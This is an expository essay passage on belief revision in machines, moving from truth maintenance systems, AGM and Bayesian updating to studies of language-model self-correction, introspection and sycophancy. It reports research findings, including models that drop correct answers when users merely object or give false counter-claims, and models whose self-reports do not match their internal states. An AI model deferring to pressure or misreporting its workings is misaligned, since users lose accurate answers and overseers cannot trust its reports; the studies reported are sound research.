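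That standard is low, because the program detects contradictions, and false entries may not contradict each other. If nobody mentions penguins, it will plan a roof for Pip without detecting a problem. The example also doesn't show that the program has beliefs. Doyle thought it was often convenient to call the entries beliefs, but said that the method applies much more generally, and Searle would add that the word "penguin" means nothing to the machine. The example counts only against the claim that a machine with a fixed design can't find and remove its own errors.

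Doyle designed the method, but the correction doesn't seem to belong to him, because he had never heard of Pip. Similarly, if a teacher shows a child how to check her sums and the child later finds a mistake in her homework, we don't say that the teacher found it. In *The Foundations of Psychology*, Doyle (1982) drew a related contrast between ordinary programming, where a specification of what a program should do is meant for the human programmer, and artificial intelligence, where it is meant for the machine itself, which has to keep its own state up to date.

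### Making room for a new belief

Doyle's system was a piece of engineering. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a general theory of how a rational believer should change its beliefs, now called AGM after their initials. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) traces the history connecting the two and illustrates the problem with an example, adapted here to human terms. A woman believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that they are compatriots. She infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, then learns that it is in Brazil. Logic requires her to give up her belief about John's birthplace, about Pedro's, or about their being compatriots, but it doesn't determine which.

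The theory has three operations. *Contraction* removes a belief, along with enough others that the remaining ones no longer imply it. *Expansion* adds a belief and everything that follows from it, and removes nothing. *Revision* adds a belief while keeping the whole set consistent. The philosopher Isaac Levi saw that revision can be built from the other two, and the formula for this is called the *Levi identity*:

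*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

Here *K* is the set of beliefs, *p* is the new belief and ¬*p* is its denial. The symbols ∗, ÷ and + stand for revision, contraction and expansion. So the woman first removes the claim that Massaguassú is not in Brazil, which means giving up at least one of the three beliefs that led to it. Then she adds the claim that Massaguassú is in Brazil.

The order matters because AGM treats a believer as committed to everything that follows from her beliefs, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. If the woman added the new belief first, she would be committed to every sentence in the language, and there would be no way to tell which ones she had started with.

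To determine which beliefs to give up, AGM ranks them by how *entrenched* they are, roughly by how useful they are in explanation and further inquiry. A law of nature should usually survive a conflict with a single factual claim. How someone came to hold a belief matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives an example in which Abe and Bob both think that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob thinks that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. They had held the same opinions about the party and Smith for different reasons, and a truth maintenance system stores such reasons.

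AGM describes revision as a mathematical function that takes a set of beliefs and a new piece of information and returns a new set of beliefs. Once we have settled which beliefs are more entrenched than others, the old beliefs and the new information determine the result. The function is meant to describe ideal rationality, whoever or whatever is doing the revising. If following a fixed rule prevented a computer from revising its beliefs for a reason, it would also prevent the ideally rational believer from doing so.

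### A door that is probably locked

AGM treats belief as all or nothing. Bayesian theories give each claim a probability and use Bayes's theorem to change it when evidence arrives. Suppose a home-security program gives a probability of 0.95 to the front door being locked. This starting value is called the *prior*. A sensor then reports that the door is unlocked. It gives that report 80% of the time when the door is unlocked and 4% of the time when it is locked, so the report is 20 times likelier if the door is unlocked. The new probability that the door is locked is

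(0.95 × 0.04) / (0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.038 / 0.078 ≈ 0.49.

A single report has reduced near-certainty to about an even chance. A second, independent report of the same kind would reduce the probability to about 0.05.

If the prior had been 1, the 0.05 in the formula would be 0, and the answer would be 0.04 / 0.04, which is 1. No number of reports could change it. With a prior of 0.999999, five such reports would lower the probability to about 0.24. Both programs follow the same fixed rule, but only the one with the lower prior can correct itself. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic doesn't settle. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken.

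AGM has similar options. A program that followed the standard version would accept any new information it was given, whether or not it was true. Makinson proposed a version in which a believer rejects any new information that contradicts certain core beliefs, so a false core belief would stay in place. Helton holds that believers must be able to revise their beliefs. On that view, neither such a core belief nor a probability stuck at 1 would count as a belief.

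Unlike Doyle's program, the security program goes from 0.95 to 0.49 without marking its earlier estimate as wrong. That estimate may have been right given the evidence the program had at the time. So a program can revise its estimates for good reasons without identifying any error.

### When the rule is the mistake

A defender of the argument can accept all this and raise the stronger objection that the rule these programs follow to correct their conclusions may itself be mistaken. A program with a mistaken rule will make bad corrections and have no way to detect the mistake.

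AGM contains a good example. One of its principles, *recovery*, is that if you give up a belief and later accept it again, you should get back every belief you lost by giving it up. That seems right for someone who stops believing she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it there. But suppose a man reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells him the book is a novel, so he stops believing she had any children. Later he learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under recovery, he should again believe she had both a son and a daughter, though his only source for that is a novel. Philosophers noticed the problem because the result struck them as absurd, but a program that applied recovery would not detect it, since its entries would be consistent.

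Hypotheses that the design leaves out cause a similar problem. Suppose the door sensor has come loose and sends meaningless reports. The security program will shift probability back and forth between "locked" and "unlocked", but it will never conclude that the sensor is loose, because that isn't one of its hypotheses. Leaving a hypothesis out has the same effect as giving it a probability of 0, but is harder to spot. The designers could add the hypothesis that something else is going on. The program would then need a probability for each report under that hypothesis, and the hypothesis is too vague to determine one.

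A second rule could check the first, for example by raising an alarm when the reports fit none of the hypotheses well. But the second rule may also be mistaken, and so may a third rule that checks the second. A program is finite, so the series of checks must end, apparently with a rule that nothing checks.

Computers keep programs in the same kind of memory as data, so a program can rewrite its own rules, including the ones it uses for rewriting. At any moment it relies on some rule that it isn't questioning, but this needn't always be the same rule, so no single rule has to be permanently beyond correction. However, a program that judges its rules poorly may replace a good one with a bad one.

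A design also doesn't have to list its hypotheses one by one. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff showed how to give some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could express. A program *n* binary digits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra digit halves the weight but never reduces it to zero. No computer can carry out the full calculation, and any practical approximation will leave some hypotheses unexamined. Such a machine is limited mostly by time and memory, rather than by a designer's failure to think of loose sensors.

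### Do people escape this?

Human brains have causes too. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued that if chemical processes in his brain produced his opinions, then the laws of chemistry determined those opinions rather than the laws of logic. He withdrew the argument in 1954. A pocket calculator shows the flaw in it. Physics determines every digit on the screen, but the digits are still correct because the makers arranged the circuits to produce the same results as arithmetic. Natural selection and learning may have done something similar for brains, though much less perfectly.

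Suppose a man believes his keys are in his coat pocket, and drops that belief when he finds the pocket empty. Even if a scientist could have predicted this from the state of his brain, he still dropped the belief because the pocket was empty, and he would have kept it if he had felt the keys. Adding chance wouldn't make him more rational. If a random event in his brain had wiped out the belief, he would have lost it without revising it. So anyone who thinks that causes rule out revising a belief for a reason must accept that, depending on what neuroscience finds, people may never revise their beliefs either.

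The regress of rules also affects people. In an 1895 story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds the rule connecting them as a further premise. The tortoise then asks for another premise to connect all of those to the conclusion, and so on without end. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion without first consulting a rule about whether to draw it.

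Otto Neurath compared us to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in dry dock. W. V. Quine, who adopted the comparison, held that any belief can be revised, even a law of logic, but that we can judge a belief only by relying on others. Someone who suspects that his eyes are deceiving him can touch the object or ask a friend what she sees, but he can't check all his ways of finding things out at once, because any check would rely on one of them. The objection that a machine can correct its errors only from within its design would therefore apply to people too.

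People seem to be better than the security program at thinking of hypotheses that nobody gave them. A householder who gets contradictory reports will soon wonder whether the sensor is faulty. But our range may have limits too. A dog can't consider whether the earth goes round the sun, and there may be truths that human brains are equally unable to consider. A person can correct far more than a simple program can, but the argument needed the machine to be unable to correct anything.

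### Fodor's fridge

Holism, Quine's view that any belief may bear on any other, raises a further problem for programs. Schaefer (2011), in *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism*, gives the example of striking a dry, well-made match. We expect it to light. It won't if it is in a strong electromagnetic field, unless it is also inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that keeps such fields out. Even in the cage, it won't light if the room has no oxygen. Each exception has its own exceptions, so almost anything we learn could matter to almost anything we have concluded.

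The *frame problem* began as a puzzle about action. When a robot moves a cup, its program has to work out that the walls are still the same colour, preferably without going through a list of everything that hasn't changed. Jerry Fodor and others asked more generally how a thinker can tell which of its beliefs a new piece of information bears on without checking them all. Fodor illustrated the difficulty with an invented property. A particle is a *fridgeon* at a given time if and only if Fodor's fridge is on at that time. So when he switches on his fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon. A program that examined all the consequences would never finish. It should ignore fridgeons, but it would need some way to tell that they are not worth considering.

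A truth maintenance system solves only part of this problem. It saves a great deal of work by re-examining only the entries that rested on the one it retracted, but it can follow only recorded connections. AGM doesn't help much either. Almeida and Casals note that revising beliefs by its rules is computationally intractable in the worst case, so the time needed can grow far beyond what is practical as beliefs accumulate. They add that the theory gives little guidance on where entrenchment rankings should come from.

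The philosopher Robert Brandom developed Fodor's point into an argument against a certain view of artificial intelligence. On this view, we can break the ability to use language down into simpler abilities that things without language could have, combined by an algorithm. People sometimes take Brandom to have claimed that no algorithm could update beliefs. As Schaefer explains, his claim is more careful:

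1. To use language, one must be able to update one's beliefs, and this requires the ability to ignore most of what one could attend to.
2. Nobody can ignore what they can't attend to.
3. Only a creature with a language can attend to properties as complicated as being a fridgeon.
4. So only language users have the ability to ignore that updating requires.

Brandom allows that an algorithm could produce language use if the ability to ignore were among its ingredients. But we would then have explained language using something only language users can do. He also thinks nobody has any idea how to break that ability into simpler parts.

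Schaefer replies that animals face much the same problem and cope with it. Pouncing on a nearby young animal usually gets a lioness food, but not if its parents are elephants. Almost anything she notices might affect whether she should pounce, and she can combine what she notices in indefinitely many ways. While stalking a zebra, she doesn't consider whether to spin round three times, or whether the pebble by her paw is smaller than the zebra. Yet she could learn to attend to such things if a circus captured her and fed her only when she spun round. Schaefer compares her to people who never think about fridgeons until they take a philosophy class.

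Brandom could answer that the lioness can never attend to fridgeons, so her range of considerations is narrower than ours. That is true, but it doesn't seem to matter much, because her range is still far too large for her to check each item. She too needs a way to leave most of it out, and she manages this without language. Her success doesn't show how she does it, or that a program could do the same.

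Schaefer also suspects that the problem looks worse than it is because philosophers want a justification for ignoring what we ignore. We accept that a lioness attends to some things and not others because of her biology and her past, and the same may be true of us. People also miss relevant connections. A man may know that the clocks go forward tonight and that his train leaves at seven, and still miss the train. Requiring a machine never to overlook anything relevant holds it to a standard that no person meets.

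### Systems that learn what to ignore

In 2011 Schaefer said that engineers usually avoided the frame problem by limiting in advance what a program could treat as relevant. A typical language model instead calculates how much each earlier piece of the context will influence what comes next, and training shapes that calculation. If you ask a current model whether a match will light in a jar of pure nitrogen, it will normally answer that it won't, though nobody had to list a lack of oxygen as an exception to a rule about matches.

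Brandom suggested that people acquire such abilities by training rather than by running an algorithm. But a trained model does run an algorithm, made up of an enormous number of simple arithmetical operations that don't require language. If a model can tell what to ignore, then operations that don't require language can be combined to do so. Brandom might object that a list of billions of weights explains nothing, which is fair if the aim is to understand how language works. He might also say that the model's ability comes from the people who wrote its training text. Perhaps it does, but children also learn a lot about what matters from people who talk to them.

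Fodor's worry still applies, because a model may overlook the one sentence in its context that should change its answer, and its makers can't check every such case in advance. Only experiments can show how often this happens, or how closely changes in a model's beliefs follow Bayes's theorem.

Programmers wrote the security system's rule for responding to evidence, whereas a language model learns how to respond in training. Further training can therefore change a bad way of weighing evidence as well as a bad conclusion. But the model's weights are fixed during a conversation, so a model that has learned to trust a bad kind of evidence can't remove that tendency then. It can still produce text that works against the tendency, for instance by listing reasons to distrust a source before answering.

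## Can a language model detect its own mistakes?

A truth maintenance system detects an error when two of its entries contradict each other. A language model has no such list of entries and the reasons for them, so it would need another way to detect a wrong answer that nobody has pointed out.

People can register a mistake without knowing they made it. In 2010 the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists copy words while a computer secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted others. The typists slowed down after their own errors but not after the inserted ones. Yet when asked, they tended to say that the inserted errors were theirs and that they had typed the corrected words correctly.

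In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, the philosopher Eno Agolli (2026) distinguishes three ways a system can have information. A system *contains* whatever information someone could in principle recover by examining its internal states. It *uses* information that affects which conclusions it reaches and keeps. Information is *available to its self-assessment* if it affects the system's judgments about whether its conclusions are justified. Information about their errors slowed the typists' fingers, but it wasn't available to them when they said who had made the errors.

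### What a model contains

The simplest way to test whether a model can detect its own mistakes is to ask it whether its answer is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models propose answers and then give the probability that each was true. The larger models were well *calibrated* on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format, meaning that about 80% of the answers they rated 80% likely were right. The models judged an answer more accurately after seeing many of their other answers to the same question.

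*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared asking a model whether its answer was right with examining its internal states. These are the long lists of numbers a model computes for each fragment of text, in a series of stages called layers. The researchers had four small models answer questions from ten datasets and marked each answer right or wrong. They then trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the mark from the internal states alone. The probe worked best on the states at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

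Each method's score is how often it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one model on one set of trivia questions, the probe scored 0.85 and asking the model scored 0.74. On sentences designed to reveal gender bias, the same model's probe scored 0.92, while asking the model scored at most 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

Some of this signal may be about the question rather than the answer. On the trivia set, a probe scored 0.76 using only the states at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. It may have picked up which questions were hard for the model. But the researchers also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Difficulty can't guide that choice, because it is the same for every answer to a question. Accuracy still rose, in some cases by 30 to 40 points, and the largest gains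 came where the model had shown no preference for the right answer. So a model can contain information about which answer is right and still usually give a wrong one.

The probe's success doesn't show that the model noticed its own mistakes, because the researchers trained the probe to find them using answers they had already marked. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely did better than a method that used only the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. The exceptions were mostly tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. So there seems to be no single internal signal for "false" that a model could check.

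### Asking a model to look again

If a model contains information about its errors, asking it to review its work might lead it to use that information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this by having models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again. On a sample of 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89% after two. On questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

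Earlier studies had reported improvements, but their researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's score on the everyday questions rose to 89.7%. But on a multiple-choice test, even someone guessing would do better if told that their first choice was wrong. When GPT-3.5 wasn't told whether it was right, it kept most of its answers to the maths problems, and it made right answers wrong more often than it corrected wrong ones.

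A request to find problems might suggest that there are some, but more neutral wording didn't help. GPT-4-Turbo's score on the maths problems still fell from 91.5% to 88% after it was told that its answer could be right or wrong. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models lack the knowledge to correct an error or have it and fail to use it. He gave 14 models without special training in reasoning the same mistake in two ways. In one version the user had made it, and in the other it appeared in the model's own unfinished reply. His measure of the difference, the *blind spot*, is

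1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when it is the user's).

The models often failed to correct errors in their own work that they corrected when a user made them. A model that recovered from 80% of users' errors and 20% of its own would have a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The average across the models was 64.5%.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. But since every test case contained an error, the experiment doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. Tsui traced the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary datasets he examined, the typical example answer contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however", because people prefer polished answers.

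Tsui planted these errors, so the 64.5% doesn't measure how often models miss errors in normal use. He also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They therefore had the knowledge to catch at least that share, but may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the rest.

### What reasoning models do

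*Reasoning models* produce a long stretch of working before they give a final answer. Many of them learn to do this by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training adjusts its weights to make the kind of working that led to right answers more likely. If rechecking a step tends to produce right answers, the model learns to do it more often, even if nobody shows it an example of a correction. Other reasoning models learn by imitating the working of models trained this way. Tsui found little or no blind spot in either kind.

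Reasoning models also seem to contain more information about their errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether the intermediate answers of six reasoning models were correct. Five of these models had learned by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. On the scale that Orgad and colleagues used, the probes generally scored above 0.7 and in the best case above 0.9. A probe on a similar model without this training did much worse. The reasoning models often kept checking an answer even when they contained information that it was right. Using a probe to stop them as soon as an answer looked right cut the text they produced by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy.

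In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much that extra checking achieved. They tested four models trained by reinforcement learning and four trained by imitation on five sets of maths problems. They marked each point in the working where a model reached a possible answer, and called the text between one answer and the next a *reflection*. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Everything after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

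These figures understate how well reflection works, because only wrong answers need correcting. If 80% of a model's first answers were right and reflection added 2 points, it would have removed a tenth of the errors. The method also misses any mistake that a model corrects before giving its first answer, since that answer counts as right.

Still, Kang and colleagues found little evidence that training on reflections teaches models to fix their answers. They trained two ordinary models on reasoning that contained either one reflection or six. The models trained on six did about 4 points better, but nearly all of that gain came from more accurate first answers.

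Reinforcement learning may mainly change where a model reconsiders. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning left the total amount of backtracking in small models about the same, but shifted it towards problems they could solve. Training the models to imitate examples reduced backtracking on all problems.

Some experimental models reason in internal states instead of text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one such model settled on an answer to a multiple-choice question and then switched to another in 32% of cases. In 72% of these reversals, the answer it dropped was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance. So the reversals weren't random, although only 52% ended on the right answer. The model was more accurate on questions where it reversed.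 The paper attributes this to the reversals, but the model may have reversed more often on questions it was already more likely to get right.

It is hard to teach models to correct their own mistakes by training them on planted ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on planted errors and their corrections did not learn to correct their own, even when the planted errors covered a wide range of plausible mistakes. Tsui had more success training with 5,306 examples from reasoning models, which reduced one model's blind spot by 76%, but he measured this on planted errors.

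Kang and colleagues' models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may catch more of their mistakes. *Reflective Recovery* (September 2026) still says that models often fail to recognise their mistakes in multi-step reasoning, but the studies it cites for this are from 2024 and 2025.

### Bread, oceans and injected thoughts

A model's statements about its own workings are weak evidence, because it learned from people's descriptions of their thoughts and can produce similar descriptions whatever is happening inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026) therefore changed the internal states of several Claude models and checked whether their reports changed to match.

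He recorded a model's internal states when it was about to talk about a particular word, and subtracted the average of its states for other words. This left a pattern that stood for the concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its internal states, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial succeeded only if the model said it had detected something before it mentioned the word, and also named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the pattern was added at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. It still said no to unrelated questions during injections, so the injections weren't simply making it say yes more often.

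One of the failures shows how a model can use information that it can't report. After an injection of the concept "ocean", the model said it detected no injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the model's wording but not its judgment about whether a thought had been injected.

Another experiment tested something closer to noticing a mistake. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into its states from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended, much as the typists took the blame for errors they hadn't made. The model was apparently checking its reply against its earlier states.

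Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable. When he asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed one. An injected concept also isn't a false belief, so a model that detected every injection might still miss its own factual errors, such as one about the capital of Connecticut.

A model's reports can also depend heavily on what it has just read. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model, which almost always denied it, even though its middle layers carried a clear signal of the injection. The signal grew weaker in the last layers. After the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections instead of 0.3%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

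### Should a model always believe its own criticism?

Agolli argues that when a model judges one of its conclusions to be unjustified, dropping that conclusion can make the model worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

In his main example, an AI agent studies the source code of a software library and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. The code is *first-order evidence* because it bears directly on whether the function is safe. A reliable evaluator then warns the agent that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but doesn't identify a particular mistake. The warning is *higher-order evidence*, or evidence about whether the agent's reasoning was sound. The warning is misleading here, but the agent can't know that. When the agent assesses its own reasoning, it accepts the warning, yet it still believes the function is unsafe.

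This is a case of *epistemic akrasia*, which is believing something while also believing that one's present evidence doesn't justify it. Many philosophers think a rational person is never in this state, but that leaves open which of the two beliefs to give up. On one view, the warning takes away the agent's justification, so the belief about the function should go. Michael Titelbaum thinks the mistaken judgment about the reasoning should go instead. Others think the agent may keep both, because the code supports the belief about the function and the warning supports the judgment about the reasoning.

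A practical argument supports dropping the conclusion whichever of them is right. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks a belief can stay justified after a misleading warning, but she still criticises people who ignore such warnings. If warnings are usually accurate, people do better by heeding all of them than by heeding none. Heeding only the accurate ones would be better still, but people normally can't do that, because they would have to be sensitive to mistakes they had failed to detect.

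Agolli replies that a machine might be sensitive to such mistakes. The process that decides whether to keep a conclusion might use a signal of whether the reasoning was sound, even if the machine's self-assessment can't access that signal. The behavior of the typists' fingers suggests that people sometimes have a similar split. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence in an answer predicts whether it will keep the answer after contrary advice.

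### A thousand warnings

In Agolli's example, an agent receives warnings that 1,000 of its conclusions come from defective reasoning. The warnings are accurate for 900 of them, and the other 100 come from sound reasoning. The agent scores 1 for each sound conclusion it keeps, −1 for each defective one it keeps, and 0 for any it drops.

If the agent drops all the conclusions, it scores 0. If it keeps them all, it scores 100 − 900 = −800. An agent with no other information should therefore heed every warning. But suppose it has an internal signal that is present for 95% of sound conclusions and 5% of defective ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 sound ones and 45 defective ones, and scores 95 − 45 = 50.

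The self-assessment can't use this signal, but it can use another cue, such as a quick, fallible check of the disputed step. It approves a conclusion if the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise.

| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Sound | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

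The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, approving 40 sound conclusions and rejecting 880 defective ones. But a rule that makes the agent drop every conclusion its self-assessment rejects would change only the 101 cases in the second row, where the agent would otherwise have kept the conclusion. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those, so the rule would reduce the score from 50 to 37.

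The figure of 920 is less impressive than it sounds, since a self-assessment that rejected everything would be right 900 times. But Agolli is still right that we need to know how reliable the self-assessment is in the cases where it would overrule the agent, and we can't learn that from its overall record.

Agolli acknowledges that the result depends on the numbers. If the agent lost 2 points for each defective conclusion it kept, the 101 disputed cases would score 57 − 88 = −31, and it should drop them. The signal is also very good. It would score 0.95 on the scale that Orgad and colleagues used, compared with 0.85 for their probe on the trivia questions.

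Agolli thinks the agent should still take its self-assessment into account. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that fail the self-assessment are defective, compared with 1 of the 39 that pass. So a failure is a good reason to check a conclusion before reporting it. If each check deducts 0.2 points and always reveals whether the reasoning was sound, checking the conclusions that failed raises the average score per report from about 0.13 to 0.36, whereas checking those that passed lowers it from 0.95 to 0.77. The agent does best if it keeps the conclusions that failed and has them checked.

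In other cases the self-assessment is right and the agent should follow it. Agolli describes an auditing agent that sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in that ledger aren't unique, and the agent's self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. This looks just like the conflict over the software library, except that here the agent should drop its conclusion. So training a model to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree isn't a safe solution, because the model might learn to approve whatever it concludes. Agolli would rather give the self-assessment access to the signal and let it keep its own checks.

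He says that no current system is known to fit his model. Existing studies measure whether answers are correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. Nobody has shown that a signal of sound reasoning guides what a model keeps after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to the model's self-assessment. He also doesn't count conflicting answers to two prompts alone as akrasia. The conclusion would have to guide the agent's further reasoning and action, and the criticism would have to affect how the agent reports and checks the conclusion.

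### Can a model recognise an error from within?

Step 2 of the argument from error is that a computer cannot recognise its own mistakes from within. The probes don't refute this, because researchers trained them from outside the model. The small gains that reasoning models make after their first answers are better evidence against it. Nobody tells the model that its first answer is wrong, yet its later changes correct wrong answers more often than they replace right ones. There would be no reason to expect this if "wait" were only a habit of style.

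A defender could reply that replacing an answer isn't the same as recognising an error. Davidson's man with the empty pocket had to believe that his earlier belief was false. A reasoning model's working often includes a statement that an earlier step was wrong and a reason, such as a sum coming out differently the second time. The model then appears to be applying a standard to its own work. But the text may not accurately describe the computation that changed the answer. The model may have used information about the error and then produced a plausible reason that played no part in the change.

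Even if the defender is right about that, the experiments show only that the tested models often fail to recognise their own errors. Many writers overlook a missing word in their own draft that they would notice in someone else's, but we don't conclude from this that they have no beliefs about what they wrote.

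## Does a language model change its mind for good reasons?

A user may object to a model's answer, or a document in the context may contradict it. A good reasoner changes its answer if the objection or the document gives it a reason to, and otherwise keeps it. A model can fail to do this by holding on to a wrong answer against good evidence, as people often do, or by giving up a right answer just because somebody objected. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model defers to a user more than the user's reasons justify.

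*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two short conversations. In the first, a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, then says he is a poet after the user expresses doubt without offering any evidence. In the second, a model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, then corrects itself after the user supplies a reference note about Max Bruch's concerto.

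Early tests mostly looked at one kind of change at a time. In the FlipFlop experiments, Laban and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a question and then challenged the answer, sometimes just by asking for reassurance, and performance dropped. The effect has lasted. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, and a false counter-claim changed 15–34%.

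Belief-R (Wilie and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models revise a conclusion when new information undermines it, just as learning that Pip is a penguin undermines the conclusion that Pip can fly. Even large models scored near chance. They sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes failed to make changes that the evidence called for. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that good evidence made two older models more confident, as it should, but that irrelevant text also affected them. GPT-3.5's stated confidence on a set of science questions fell from 0.85 to 0.71 when it read evidence about a different question.

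*BeliefScope* (2026) reports that most tests of sycophancy don't vary the evidence and the pressure separately. If a user both insists and gives a reason, such a test can't show whether the insistence or the reason changed the answer.

### How much contrary advice should count

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared how much advice swayed a model with how much it should have. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers worked out its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. They then told it that another model had chosen the other latitude, and how often that adviser was right. The adviser was invented, so they could set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. In some trials they also hid the model's first answer from it, which nobody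 can do with a person.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, behaved as if it had a confidence threshold. It nearly always switched to the adviser's answer when its confidence was below the threshold, but abruptly became resistant to switching above it.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which the model began to keep its answer more often than not | The same point for an ideal reasoner |
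|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 0.70 |

The last column follows from Bayes's theorem. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of *p*, and an adviser who is right with probability *a* disagrees. The odds on the model's answer are then

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*) / *a*,

which is above 1 exactly when *p* is greater than *a*. So the model should side with whichever of the two is more likely to be right. An adviser who is right half the time on a question with two answers is no better than a coin, and should change nobody's mind. Yet at a confidence of 0.7, the model usually gave way even to that adviser. Across all the accuracies, contrary advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes's theorem allows, whereas advice that agreed with it had roughly the right effect.

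When the model could see its first answer, it changed its mind after contrary advice in 39% of trials, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence even when the adviser gave no opinion, although the model had learned nothing new about the city. The model wasn't simply copying the answer it saw, because when the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and showed it a wrong answer as its own, it changed the answer about three-quarters of the time.

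One model both clung to its earlier answer and overreacted to criticism. In an ordinary conversation the model can see its earlier answer, and the two mistakes partly cancel. After contrary advice, its confidence was on average 0.30 too low when its answer was hidden and only 0.09 too high when its answer was visible. Its confidence was more accurate when it could see its answer, but not because it judged the advice better.

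These models are now old, but newer ones also seem to favor their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six newer models were up to 26% more confident in an answer they had given than in the same answer from a user. This fits Tsui's finding that models correct mistakes in a user's work that they leave uncorrected in their own.

### What a belief about a coin is worth

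A model's confidence doesn't show how easily new evidence would change it. Imagine two people who both think a coin has an even chance of landing heads. One has seen one head in two tosses, and the other has seen 20 in 40. If they began with no view about the coin, then after *k* heads in *n* tosses each should give heads a probability of (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). One more head moves the first person from 0.5 to 0.6, but the second only to about 0.51.

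In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's *content*, which is the estimate, from its *weight*, which is how many new observations the estimate counts for. For an ideal observer, an estimate based on 40 tosses has a weight of 40. To measure a model's weight, they gave it different starting information followed by the same new tosses, and worked out how strongly its answer depended on each. If the starting information counts for twice as much as 16 new tosses, the weight is 32.

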